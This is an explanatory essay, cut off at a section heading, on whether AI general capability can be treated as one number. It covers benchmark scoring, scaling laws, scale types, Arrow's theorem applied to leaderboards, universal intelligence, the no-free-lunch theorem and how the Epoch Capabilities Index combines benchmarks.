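# Is general capability a single quantity in AI systems?

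## The dispute and the background it needs

General capability is how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system does across a wide range of tasks, treated as a single amount. Journalists call a new model more capable than the last one, researchers plot capability against time, and lawmakers attach duties to models above a certain size. This way of speaking works if capability behaves something like temperature, where one reading per object is enough to tell which of two objects is hotter. Researchers disagree about how far that holds for AI systems.

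GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good example of what they disagree about. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The foundation ARC Prize tested the model on games whose rules a player has to work out without instructions. According to its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, though its score on these games depended a good deal on the software around the model. In October, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reported the same model's results on 522 questions about pictures and short videos, such as whether a car can fit between two parked sedans or why a person stops running after a bus. Twenty human annotators answered 93.1% correctly, and GPT-6 Astra, at its highest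 reasoning effort, answered 53.6% correctly.

The mathematics supports the claim that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than those twenty people, but the bus example counts against it.

The gap appears on other tests too. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), an earlier model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 visual tasks on which three people averaged 96.1%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while on a test of reading analogue clocks the best model got 50.1% right and people got 90.1%. But some of the gap comes from how researchers pick the questions. Guo and colleagues kept a question only if reviewers agreed unanimously on the answer, which raises the human score. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) also removed questions that models already answered reliably, which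 partly explains why their best model result was only 65.6%, for GPT-6 Astra. The best models also now rarely fail on very simple prompts. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured single-try success rates of 96% to 98% for the top five.

GPT-6 Astra trailed people badly but scored highest of the 25 models that Guo and colleagues compared. (Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now slightly ahead on the Scale Labs leaderboard for the same test, at 55.4%, well within the margin of error.) Comparing a model's capability with a person's is different from comparing it with another model's, and a single number might work for comparisons between models but not for those with people.

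### The two views

The **single-quantity view** is that one number captures most of what matters about how capable a system is. Its defenders can accept every weak spot described above. Their evidence is that scores on tests with little in common tend to rise together from one model to the next. When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table in which the model beat all earlier ones on nineteen different tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one possible cause, which it calls the "deep" world: a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In such a world, the bus question is a local lag of a kind that stronger models will have less often, and a user learns more about a new model from the one number than from any single test.

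The **profile view** holds that capability is a set of separate abilities that no single number can represent. Its strong form adds that a model's strength can differ from one ability to another in ways that matter to people making decisions, and that averaging hides these differences. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines many tests into one score. Its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tied with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 61 points, 5 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the questions about everyday scenes, however, Guo and colleagues measured 53.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tied index scores would have been little help to someone choosing between the two models for a household robot.

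The profile view has its own explanation for why scores rise together, which Epoch AI calls the "contingent" world and presents as the alternative to the deep world. In the contingent world, models can have many abilities, but a developer has to do unrelated work to improve each one. Customers want models that do everything, so developers pay for all of this work at once. Scores then rise together because of how companies spend their money, not because anything inside the model links them. Epoch AI notes that benchmark scores look the same in both worlds to a first approximation, which is the main reason a quick look at the leaderboards cannot settle the dispute.

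Different groups lean on each view:

- Index builders need the single-quantity view to be at least roughly right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into one "general capability" scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and likens it to an IQ test.
- Forecasters who extend a line of past progress into the future need a quantity to draw the line through.
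- Lawmakers who want a rule that applies before anyone knows what a model can do need something they can count early.
- Critics of all three start from the profile. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, writing from Google DeepMind, call frontier models "jagged": expert at many hard tasks, and bad at some that most people find simple. They want developers to measure this unevenness, and they argue that doing so has direct implications for safety and governance.

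These camps overlap. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and it reports a little evidence for the contingent world in its essay on the two worlds. Most people in this debate accept that there is some common factor and some unevenness, but they disagree about which should guide a forecast or a law.

### How developers build models, and how others test them

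A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Testers give the same tasks to many models, mark the answers using an answer key, a program or another AI model, and report a score, usually the percentage correct. The choice of scoring rule can change the score substantially. Su and colleagues let a model try each question three times and counted it as solved if any try succeeded. Kelly and colleagues also applied a much stricter rule, under which a model had to answer correctly on every repeat of a question and of its close variants. Five models that scored 96% to 98% on a single try averaged 85.8% under that rule. A benchmark stops distinguishing between the best models once they score near 100%, which Epoch AI says usually takes one to three years. Index builders combine benchmarks largely because no single one stays useful long enough to track a decade of progress.

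Developers make a modern language model in two stages. In **pretraining**, they take a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and run it over trillions of short pieces of text called tokens. At each position the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. An algorithm compares these with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The network picks up whatever grammar, chemistry or chess helps lower its average error, without being taught any of these subjects separately.

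**Post-training** is everything developers do after pretraining to make the model useful. They train it on example answers, adjust it towards answers that human raters prefer, and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Pretraining has one broad objective, which makes it easy to imagine a single underlying ability. In post-training, developers choose which skills to work on, and can train a model on programming but not on reading clocks, which suggests a set of separate abilities. A good part of the dispute depends on how far post-training on one task improves performance on others, which is an open question.

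**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the **FLOP**, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. (FLOP per second, a measure of how fast a chip runs, is a different thing.) For the usual kind of language model, a rule of thumb gives the compute for pretraining as

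$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text comes to $6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{13}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

People care about this number because of scaling laws. A **scaling law** is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's error to the resources that went into it. A common form is

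$$L(C) = E + aC^{-b}$$

Here $L$ is the model's average error in predicting the next token, $E$ is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. The exponent $b$ is small. If it is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining removable error by about 11%. Such curves have held over many orders of magnitude, which is one reason people often treat "more compute" and "more capable" as the same thing. But $L$ is an average over a great deal of text, and we can't tell from the formula which tasks the model will be able to do at a given value of $L$.

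**Inference compute** is the computation a model uses while it answers, which training compute does not include. Recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they reply, and users can often set how long these may be. In the test with the parked cars and the bus, GPT-6 Astra produced an average of 2,896 tokens of reasoning before an answer of 40 tokens. A score therefore applies to a model at a certain setting, since the same model can do better or worse on a hard problem depending on how much computation its user pays for.

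The last tool is statistical. A **correlation** is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. For scores $x_i$ and $y_i$ of the same models on two tests, with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

If models that score above average on one test also score above average on the other, the products in the numerator are mostly positive, and so is $r$. The scores lie exactly on a rising straight line when $r$ is 1, and they have no straight-line relation when $r$ is 0.

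Guo and colleagues list separate image and video scores for all 25 models, and the correlation between the two works out at about 0.8. That is high, as one would expect from two halves of the same benchmark, but it still allows exceptions. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, ranks fourth on images and second on videos. If every model had scored ten points lower on the videos, the average video score would have been lower but the correlation $r$ would not have changed, because it depends only on how the models compare with one another. A correlation can therefore be close to 1 even when every model does far worse than a person, which is roughly the situation with the everyday scenes.

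### Where people already rely on one number

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The imaginary model with 200 billion parameters would be just over that threshold. The rule appeals in large part because a regulator can apply it without testing the model. It makes sense to the extent that models trained with more compute are more capable in the ways that worry lawmakers. If a developer can give a small model a dangerous ability by post-training it on the right data, the rule will miss that model.

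Measuring the speed of progress requires a stronger assumption, which is that a score can be treated as an amount, so that ten points gained in 2023 and ten points gained in 2025 are comparable steps. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score at each date forms a single rising line that gets steeper in April 2024. Epoch AI reads this as a 90% acceleration. Ranking every model correctly from weakest to strongest would not be enough to show whether progress had sped up.

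The dispute also affects forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Surveys and forecasting platforms collect predictions of the year it will arrive and report the median. A single year makes sense if capability is one quantity and AGI is a certain level of it, because a rising quantity passes a given level at one moment. On the profile view, the abilities that make up AGI may arrive years apart. A system might prove new theorems long before it can tell why someone stopped waiting for a bus. The date would then depend mostly on which abilities the forecaster counted as part of AGI and which of them came last.

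## Four things "a single quantity" can mean

People who rank models, plot the speed of progress or name a year for AGI all treat capability as one quantity, but they need different things to be true of it. The phrase covers at least four claims:

- The **ordering claim** is that one can rank systems from less to more capable with few reversals between tasks. A reversal is a task on which the lower-ranked of two systems scores better.
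- The **measurement claim** is that equal steps on the capability scale are equal amounts of capability, so that going from 140 to 150 is as large an improvement as going from 150 to 160.
- The **prediction claim** is that once a forecaster knows the one number, the rest of a system's profile adds little to forecasts of its performance on a new task. If $g$ is the number, $s$ the list of the system's known scores and $y$ its score on the new task, then $E[y \mid g, s] \approx E[y \mid g]$, where $E$ is the expected value given what the forecaster knows.
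- The **causal claim** is that one underlying property of a system makes it better or worse at everything. If a developer could raise that property and change nothing else, scores on all tasks would rise.

Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others, and a published ranking alone is hardly evidence for any of them. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) built an artificial benchmark of random scores for 100 models on 100 tasks. Averaging the scores still ranks the models from first to last. That ranking reflects no underlying ability, and the lower-ranked of two models wins on nearly half the tasks, so even the ordering claim is false here.

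The ordering and prediction claims can also hold without a common cause, as in Epoch AI's contingent world. In that world, a rich developer's models lead on everything, and a good score in law predicts a good score in chemistry because it indicates a large budget. The prediction would fail once the developer stopped paying for chemistry.

A real common cause can still be a poor predictor of performance. Sleeping badly makes people worse at nearly everything, but a teacher predicting a pupil's French marks will learn more from the pupil's Spanish marks than from their hours of sleep.

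### Comparing without weights

One system **dominates** another if it scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Take three systems and three tasks:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 72 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 60 | 63.3 | 62 |
| C | 95 | 75 | 65 | 78.3 | 85 |

C dominates both A and B, so it comes first under any positive weights. Neither A nor B dominates the other. B ranks above A when the three tasks have equal weights, but A ranks above B if the first task's weight rises above 0.4 and the other two share the rest equally. Two index builders who gave the first task weights of 0.39 and 0.41 would therefore publish opposite rankings of A and B from the same data. Whenever neither of two systems dominates the other, their order depends on the weights, because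 putting enough weight on a task that one system wins puts that system ahead.

Such pairs are common because a single reversal creates one. If the scores on $n$ tasks are unrelated and there are no ties, the chance that one of two given systems dominates the other is $2 \times (1/2)^n$, which is 1 in 4 for three tasks and 1 in 512 for ten. The chance is much higher when scores rise and fall together. But two models of similar strength will still rarely dominate each other on a long list of tests, because a little luck on one test can cause a reversal. So dominance works best for models that are far apart, and it often can't help a buyer choose between two leading models. The ordering claim tolerates a few reversals, so it ranks many more pairs than dominance does.

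### Order, intervals and ratios

The measurement claim is about units. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing information, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. Temperature can illustrate the three types that matter here.

An **ordinal scale** gives only the order. You can change the numbers in any way that keeps their order, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 50, 51 carry the same information. For example, early instruments called thermoscopes showed which of two things was hotter, but not by how much.

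An **interval scale** also gives the relative size of differences. Multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant and adding another constant preserves these relative sizes, as in the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit (°F = 9/5 × °C + 32). The step from 20 to 40 °C is twice the step from 10 to 20 °C, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit, where the two steps are 36 and 18 degrees.

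A **ratio scale**, such as Kelvin for temperature, has a true zero as well, and its values can be rescaled only by multiplying them by a constant. An object at 60 °C (about 333 K) is about 10% hotter than one at 30 °C (about 303 K). Dividing the Celsius figures would wrongly make it twice as hot, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary.

The measurement claim requires capability scores to form at least an interval scale, so it can be false even if the causal claim is true. According to *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011), temperature began as a matter of more and less, and instruments that registered amounts became distinguishable from thermoscopes only through Joseph Black's work around 1760. Before then, heat was already a common cause of ice melting and water boiling, but nobody had established equal units for it.

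Averaging scores assumes more than ranking them does. Suppose someone reports the odds of success for A, B and C instead of the percentages, so that 90% becomes 9 (nine successes per failure) and 50% becomes 1. The three systems still rank the same on every task. But with equal weights, A now averages 3.6 and B averages 1.8, whereas B had the higher average in percentages. C still comes first because it dominates both A and B, and dominance holds under any change of scale that preserves order.

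Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has the units needed to tell whether progress is speeding up or how large a leap a new model was. He writes that every measure is of something related to capability, and that capability itself could be a "funhouse-mirror reflection" of what is measured. The essay *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* recommends checking a score's units first, and putting sample outputs side by side to show how much better models have become.

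The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people can build up equal units of length by laying rods end to end. There is no obvious way to combine two models' capabilities like this, and the Epoch Capabilities Index gets its units from a statistical model instead. Lewis has a strong case about capability in general as things stand. The history of temperature is a reason to doubt that this has to be permanent, since someone writing in 1700 could have made a similar case about heat.

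### Averages and weakest scores

For a narrow purpose, the units are often easy to find. A help desk that receives three kinds of question in equal numbers will get about 63 right answers per 100 from B and 60 from A. The desk wants to count right answers, so the percentage is the correct unit, and the correct weights are the shares of each kind of question. Averaging suits cases like this, where each success has value on its own and strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) say in *Vote'n'Rank* that benchmarks which rank by average follow "unspoken utilitarian principles", a reference to the moral theory that adds up everyone's welfare.

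Other jobs need every part to go right. If a job consists of all three tasks in a row, and success on each is independent of success on the others, A finishes 18% of jobs (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4), B 25% and C 46%. A finishes the fewest despite its excellent first score because it fails most of the third tasks. Even if the tasks aren't independent, a system can't finish a larger share of jobs than its lowest score. Ranking by the lowest score (40 for A, 60 for B, 65 for C) gives the right order here, and converting all three scores to odds doesn't change that ranking.

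The weakest score is a poor guide to most other things. It rises only when a model improves on its worst task, and it depends heavily on which tasks are included. If a clock-reading test is added, a model that helps mathematicians may fall in the ranking even though clock reading doesn't matter to them. For someone worried about misuse, the highest score may matter most. If the first task is breaking into computer networks, A's 90 is the relevant figure, and neither its average nor its weakest score is much reassurance.

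### Merging rankings

One way to avoid the problem of units is to look only at which model beat which. Zhang and Hardt call a benchmark cardinal if it averages scores, and ordinal if it uses only each task's ranking of the models. Their main ordinal example is HELM, a test suite from Stanford University. It ranked models by mean win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins across all tasks and opponents.

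An ordinal benchmark works like an election in which tasks are the voters and models are the candidates. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for merging rankings of three or more candidates into one consistent ranking can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt restate them for benchmarks:

- No single task dictates the overall ranking.
- A model that beats another on every task ranks above it overall.
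- The overall order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task, whichever other models are on the list.
- The rule works for every possible pattern of task rankings.

Their nine-task example shows how two natural rules for combining rankings fail. From best to worst, three models rank P, Q, R on four tasks; Q, R, P on three; and R, P, Q on two. Comparing each pair by majority produces a cycle: P beats Q on six tasks, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five. Adding up each model's pairwise wins across the tasks avoids the cycle but ties P and Q at 10, with R at 7.

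Now a fourth model, S, enters. It loses to Q on all nine tasks and to P on six. Q therefore gains nine wins and P only six, and Q leads by 19 to 16, although P and Q compare with each other exactly as they did before. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for P. The rankings give 16, and Q leads either way.)

This has happened with real models. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked models from 2023 and 2024 on accuracy, speed and answer length, using HELM's results on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. When they added Llama-2 to a ranking of 15 models on world history, Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, even though Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15. They found flips of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects. However, faster models and those that give shorter answers are often less accurate, so we can infer little from this about how often tests of ability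 alone would produce a flip.

Arrow's theorem does not apply to averages of scores. A's average is 60 whoever else is on the list. But averages need units that are comparable across tasks, and ordinal rules were attractive because they don't need them. So an index builder has to either defend a choice of units or accept that an ordinal rule will break one of the conditions for some patterns of results.

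### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt measured how bad the trouble is in practice, which the theorem leaves open. Their diversity score is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically and 1 when the rankings are no more alike than random ones. Their sensitivity score is the largest change in the overall ranking that a computer search can produce while leaving each task's own ranking unchanged. For ordinal benchmarks, the search adds weaker models to a list of the top fifth. For cardinal ones, it replaces part of a task's answer key with random labels, which pulls the models' expected scores closer together without changing their order. In the average, this is equivalent to giving the task less weight, so the cardinal test repeats the case of A and B on a large scale.

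More diverse benchmarks were less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that swapped places was 0.96 across the cardinal benchmarks and 0.61 across the ordinal ones. SuperGLUE, a set of eight fairly similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and the search could swap 12% of pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed mathematics, science questions and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and the search could swap 54% of pairs.

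These are worst cases, since the search could scramble nearly all of a task's answers. When it had to keep at least half of them, the Open LLM Leaderboard's figure fell to 13%. Zhang and Hardt also attribute some of that leaderboard's disagreement to its low bar for entry. Still, the direction of the result is almost a matter of logic, because no choice of weights can reorder models that every task ranks the same way. A broad index covers more abilities, but the more its tests disagree, the more its ranking depends on its builders' choice of weights.

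A leaderboard should be hard to rig as well as stable. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on directly to bring a given model to the top. On a leaderboard of 4,507 models and 24 tasks, the median model needed 22 tasks under mean win rate and 13 under a plain average. A very high score on one task can raise a plain average a lot, but under mean win rate it adds at most one win over each rival. Mean win rate was therefore the hardest to rig, even though adding a weak model can change the rankings it produces.

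### When the rankings agree

Arrow's last condition requires a rule to work for every possible pattern of rankings, but real benchmarks do not produce every pattern. Gordienko and colleagues point out in *Beyond Arrow* that if any two rankings differ on at most one pair of models, deciding each pair by majority always gives a consistent order and meets the other conditions. The example with nine tasks shows why, since a circle among P, Q and R needs all three of the rankings P-Q-R, Q-R-P and R-P-Q, and any two of these differ on two pairs.

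They checked how often majority rankings were consistent in practice, mostly for groups of three to five models. With three measures of accuracy as the voters, the ranking was consistent every time. But those measures differed mainly in how strictly they matched the wording of an answer, so this result is less impressive than it looks. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, the ranking was consistent 81% of the time. Only 40 of 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, gave a consistent ranking.

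The reply to Arrow is therefore sound but limited, and its strength depends on how closely tests of quite different abilities agree. The main evidence for this is the correlations between benchmark scores. High agreement would support the ordering claim and make the choice of weights matter less, but it would not supply units. If a hundred tests all rank C above B and B above A, we still can't tell from those rankings which of the two gaps is larger.

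## Whether intelligence can be defined over all possible tasks

Any ranking of AI systems depends on which tasks it includes and how much each one counts. One way to try to avoid that choice is to include every possible task, as Legg and Hutter (2007) did in *Universal Intelligence*. They started from an informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula that gives any system a single number.

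### One number for every agent

An **agent** here is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, a person or a rat. An **environment** is whatever it acts in. The two take turns: the environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. Chess fits this pattern, and so does an exam. The **universal intelligence** of an agent is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

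- $\pi$ is the agent, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its score.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's **Kolmogorov complexity**, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
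- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler environments more weight so that agents would get credit for following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a longer formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the next.

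Simple environments count for much more than complex ones. Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. An agent that earns 0.6 in each of the two simpler ones and nothing in the third scores about 0.094. A specialist that earns 1 in the third and nothing in the others scores about 0.001. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a trivial program that keeps a table of which action has paid best after each observation. They also wonder whether people would score very highly, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

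No program can calculate $K$ exactly, so none can calculate the score exactly either. Legg and Hutter offered the score as a definition and left developing a test to later work. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) took up the problem of turning the definition into a test, which they call "not straightforward".

### The reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Chess, for example, has a much shorter description in a language with the rules of chess built in. Legg and Hutter therefore measure length on a fixed **reference machine**, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine changes the complexity of any task by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a switch could still change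 which of two agents scores higher, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

Eight years later, Hutter co-wrote the main objection, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which an agent's first action determines whether it gets full reward forever or none. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. An agent that happens to make the right first move scores above 0.999, and one that makes the wrong move scores below 0.001, whatever else either can do. Using a similar construction that punishes any departure from one chosen way of behaving, they prove that any computable agent, including one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its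 own reference machine, can score near the minimum on another.

The rigged machine can be similar to an ordinary one. Its designer can reduce the weight of all other environments to 0.1% by making their programs just 10 bits longer, since $2^{-10}$ is about 0.001. A short translation program is therefore little protection. Leike and Hutter considered requiring the machine to be close to some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

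That claim is somewhat stronger than the proofs support. The existence of absurd machines doesn't imply that two machines chosen in good faith would lead to conflicting judgments of Deep Blue. But nobody in this debate has defined a natural machine, so Legg and Hutter's expectation that the choice of machine would have only minor effects remains a hunch. Some critics also reject the reason for preferring simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but not the appeal to Occam's razor.

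Dominance needs no weights, but it can't rank agents here. Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. For example, a chess grandmaster and a beginner would act differently in some situation. Some possible environment leads to exactly that situation, then rewards the beginner forever and gives the grandmaster nothing. Any ranking of agents over all possible tasks therefore comes entirely from the weights.

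### No free lunch

Some people argue that general intelligence is impossible because of the **no-free-lunch theorem**, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, no method of searching for a good option among many does better than any other when averaged over all possible search problems, with every problem counting equally.

An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box holds a coin or nothing, and a searcher may open two. Two search methods both open box 1 first. The "near" method then opens box 2 if it found a coin and box 3 if it found nothing. The "far" method makes the opposite second choice.

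| Boxes 1, 2, 3 (1 = coin) | Coins found by "near" | Coins found by "far" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 1 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** |

Both methods average one coin. Any other method would too, because when all eight arrangements are equally likely, the contents of an open box give no information about the closed ones.

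The argument that the no-free-lunch theorem rules out general intelligence would also imply that a careful scientist does no better than someone rolling dice. It takes general intelligence to mean doing better than other systems across all possible problems, which the theorem shows is impossible. But over all possible problems, the scientist and the dice roller also perform equally well. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes the same point about learning, noting that the theorems, taken at face value, make all general learning futile, which contradicts experience.

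The mistake is to assume that all possible problems are equally likely in the actual world. If only the arrangements 0 0 1 and 1 1 0 ever occurred, the near method would average 1.5 coins and the far method 0.5. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that when the problems in a set are equally likely, all methods tie if and only if every reshuffling of a problem in the set is also in the set. The set of two fails this condition because reshuffling 0 0 1 gives 0 1 0, which is missing. They argue that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

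Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes equal weights, which their formula doesn't use. This is correct but incomplete, because the tie can survive unequal weights. If you weight the three arrangements with one coin in the table a hundred times as heavily as the rest, the two methods still tie. To break the tie, the weights have to favour some arrangements over reshufflings of the same contents. Weighting by simplicity does this, since a long row of boxes that alternates between coin and no coin has a much shorter description than most reshufflings of it. *Computational reach of machine learning models is independent of untrained quantum resources* (2023) mentions a kind of structure that also does this, in which neighbouring options tend to have similar values, so a searcher can move towards better ones by comparing neighbours.

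Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. They present this as another way of putting the theorem, but it is a separate and better argument, based on limited energy. It is a good reason to think that no system will be excellent at every computable task. One system can still be better than another on average over the tasks that come up, because a developer can concentrate the energy on those tasks. Neither this argument nor the theorem bears on whether a model that improves at mathematics also tends to improve at chemistry, which researchers can only find out by testing models.

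### Learning speed over a stated scope

François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defines intelligence over a stated scope of tasks rather than all possible tasks. He measures how efficiently a system acquires skill within that scope, given its priors (what it has built in from the start), its experience (how much practice it gets) and how far new situations differ from what it has practised. Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 practice games and the other after two million. The first is more intelligent over that scope, even though their skill is now identical. Chollet discounts skill because a developer can produce it with unlimited data or built-in knowledge, and the resulting system can score well on any number of tasks and still cope badly with a new one.

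Chollet's definition specifies a scope of tasks, so the no-free-lunch theorem does not undermine it. But the resulting number holds only for that scope, and choosing tests for it is difficult. Chollet designed his ARC-AGI puzzles for this purpose, intending them to be easy for people and hard to solve from memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that they may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's results on the latest ARC games and on everyday scenes gives this concern some support.

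*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that fast learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. There is more reason to doubt that capability is only fast learning. A company that fears a break-in cares whether a model can get into its network, not how many examples the model needed to learn how.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers argued publicly about whether "general" means anything when applied to intelligence. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. For example, he said people are bad at chess compared with machines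 because they lack the memory to search through enough moves.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He called brains "extremely general". He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but argued that, given enough time, memory and data, the architecture of a general system can learn anything computable. He said brains and AI foundation models come close to this. On chess, he found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

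LeCun and Hassabis agree that real systems are specialised. They disagree about whether a system must do well across all possible problems, within real limits of time and memory, to count as general. LeCun's argument depends on this requirement, and Hassabis rejects it. In a paper that answers Hassabis directly, Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues argue that even if brains could in principle compute anything, their finite memory, time and attention limit them to a tiny fraction of possible problems.

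Neither standard is much use for comparing systems. No system is general by LeCun's standard, and none ever will be. Hassabis's is too easy to meet if it is only about what a machine could do with unlimited resources, because a home computer from 1985 could run any learning program that a modern data centre runs, given enough time and memory. His remark about the 747 is more relevant because it is evidence that skills can extend well beyond the tasks that shaped them. How far they extend is a matter of degree, and researchers can investigate it in both people and AI models.

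### Arbitrary, or relative to a purpose

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace the goal of AGI with that of building systems that can learn to exceed people at any human task, and can also learn tasks outside the human range that have utility. They measure progress by speed of learning, but they leave "utility" undefined and treat its definition as a separate debate. Any developer who wants a number from their proposal will have to define utility, because a system that learns chemistry quickly and carpentry slowly has no single learning speed until someone decides how much each counts. Any single score for capability likewise needs a distribution of tasks, which mathematics alone doesn't supply.

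A score that depends on how tasks are weighted need not be arbitrary. Inflation, too, can only be measured against a chosen basket of goods. Statisticians weight the goods by what households buy, so a basket for pensioners differs from one for students. The figure is relative to a purpose, and people can check whether the basket suits that purpose. The help desk's weights are also relative to a purpose, since they come from the questions it receives.

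"General capability" is harder to defend when it isn't tied to a purpose, because there is no record of spending to base the weights on. Index builders largely use the tests that exist, which favours tasks that are easy to mark, and to that extent their weights are arbitrary. How much this matters depends on how similarly models rank across the useful tasks. Where the rankings are similar, Leike and Hutter's rigged machines are little threat to the overall ranking, because they work by putting heavy weight on environments that nobody cares about.

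## How one-number indices are built and what their units mean

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from existing benchmarks into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability at the same time. A plain average of scores would work poorly because models are often tested on different benchmarks, and 60% on a hard benchmark can be a better result than 90% on an easy one. Google DeepMind funded the study, whose authors work there and at Epoch AI.

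### From a score to a capability

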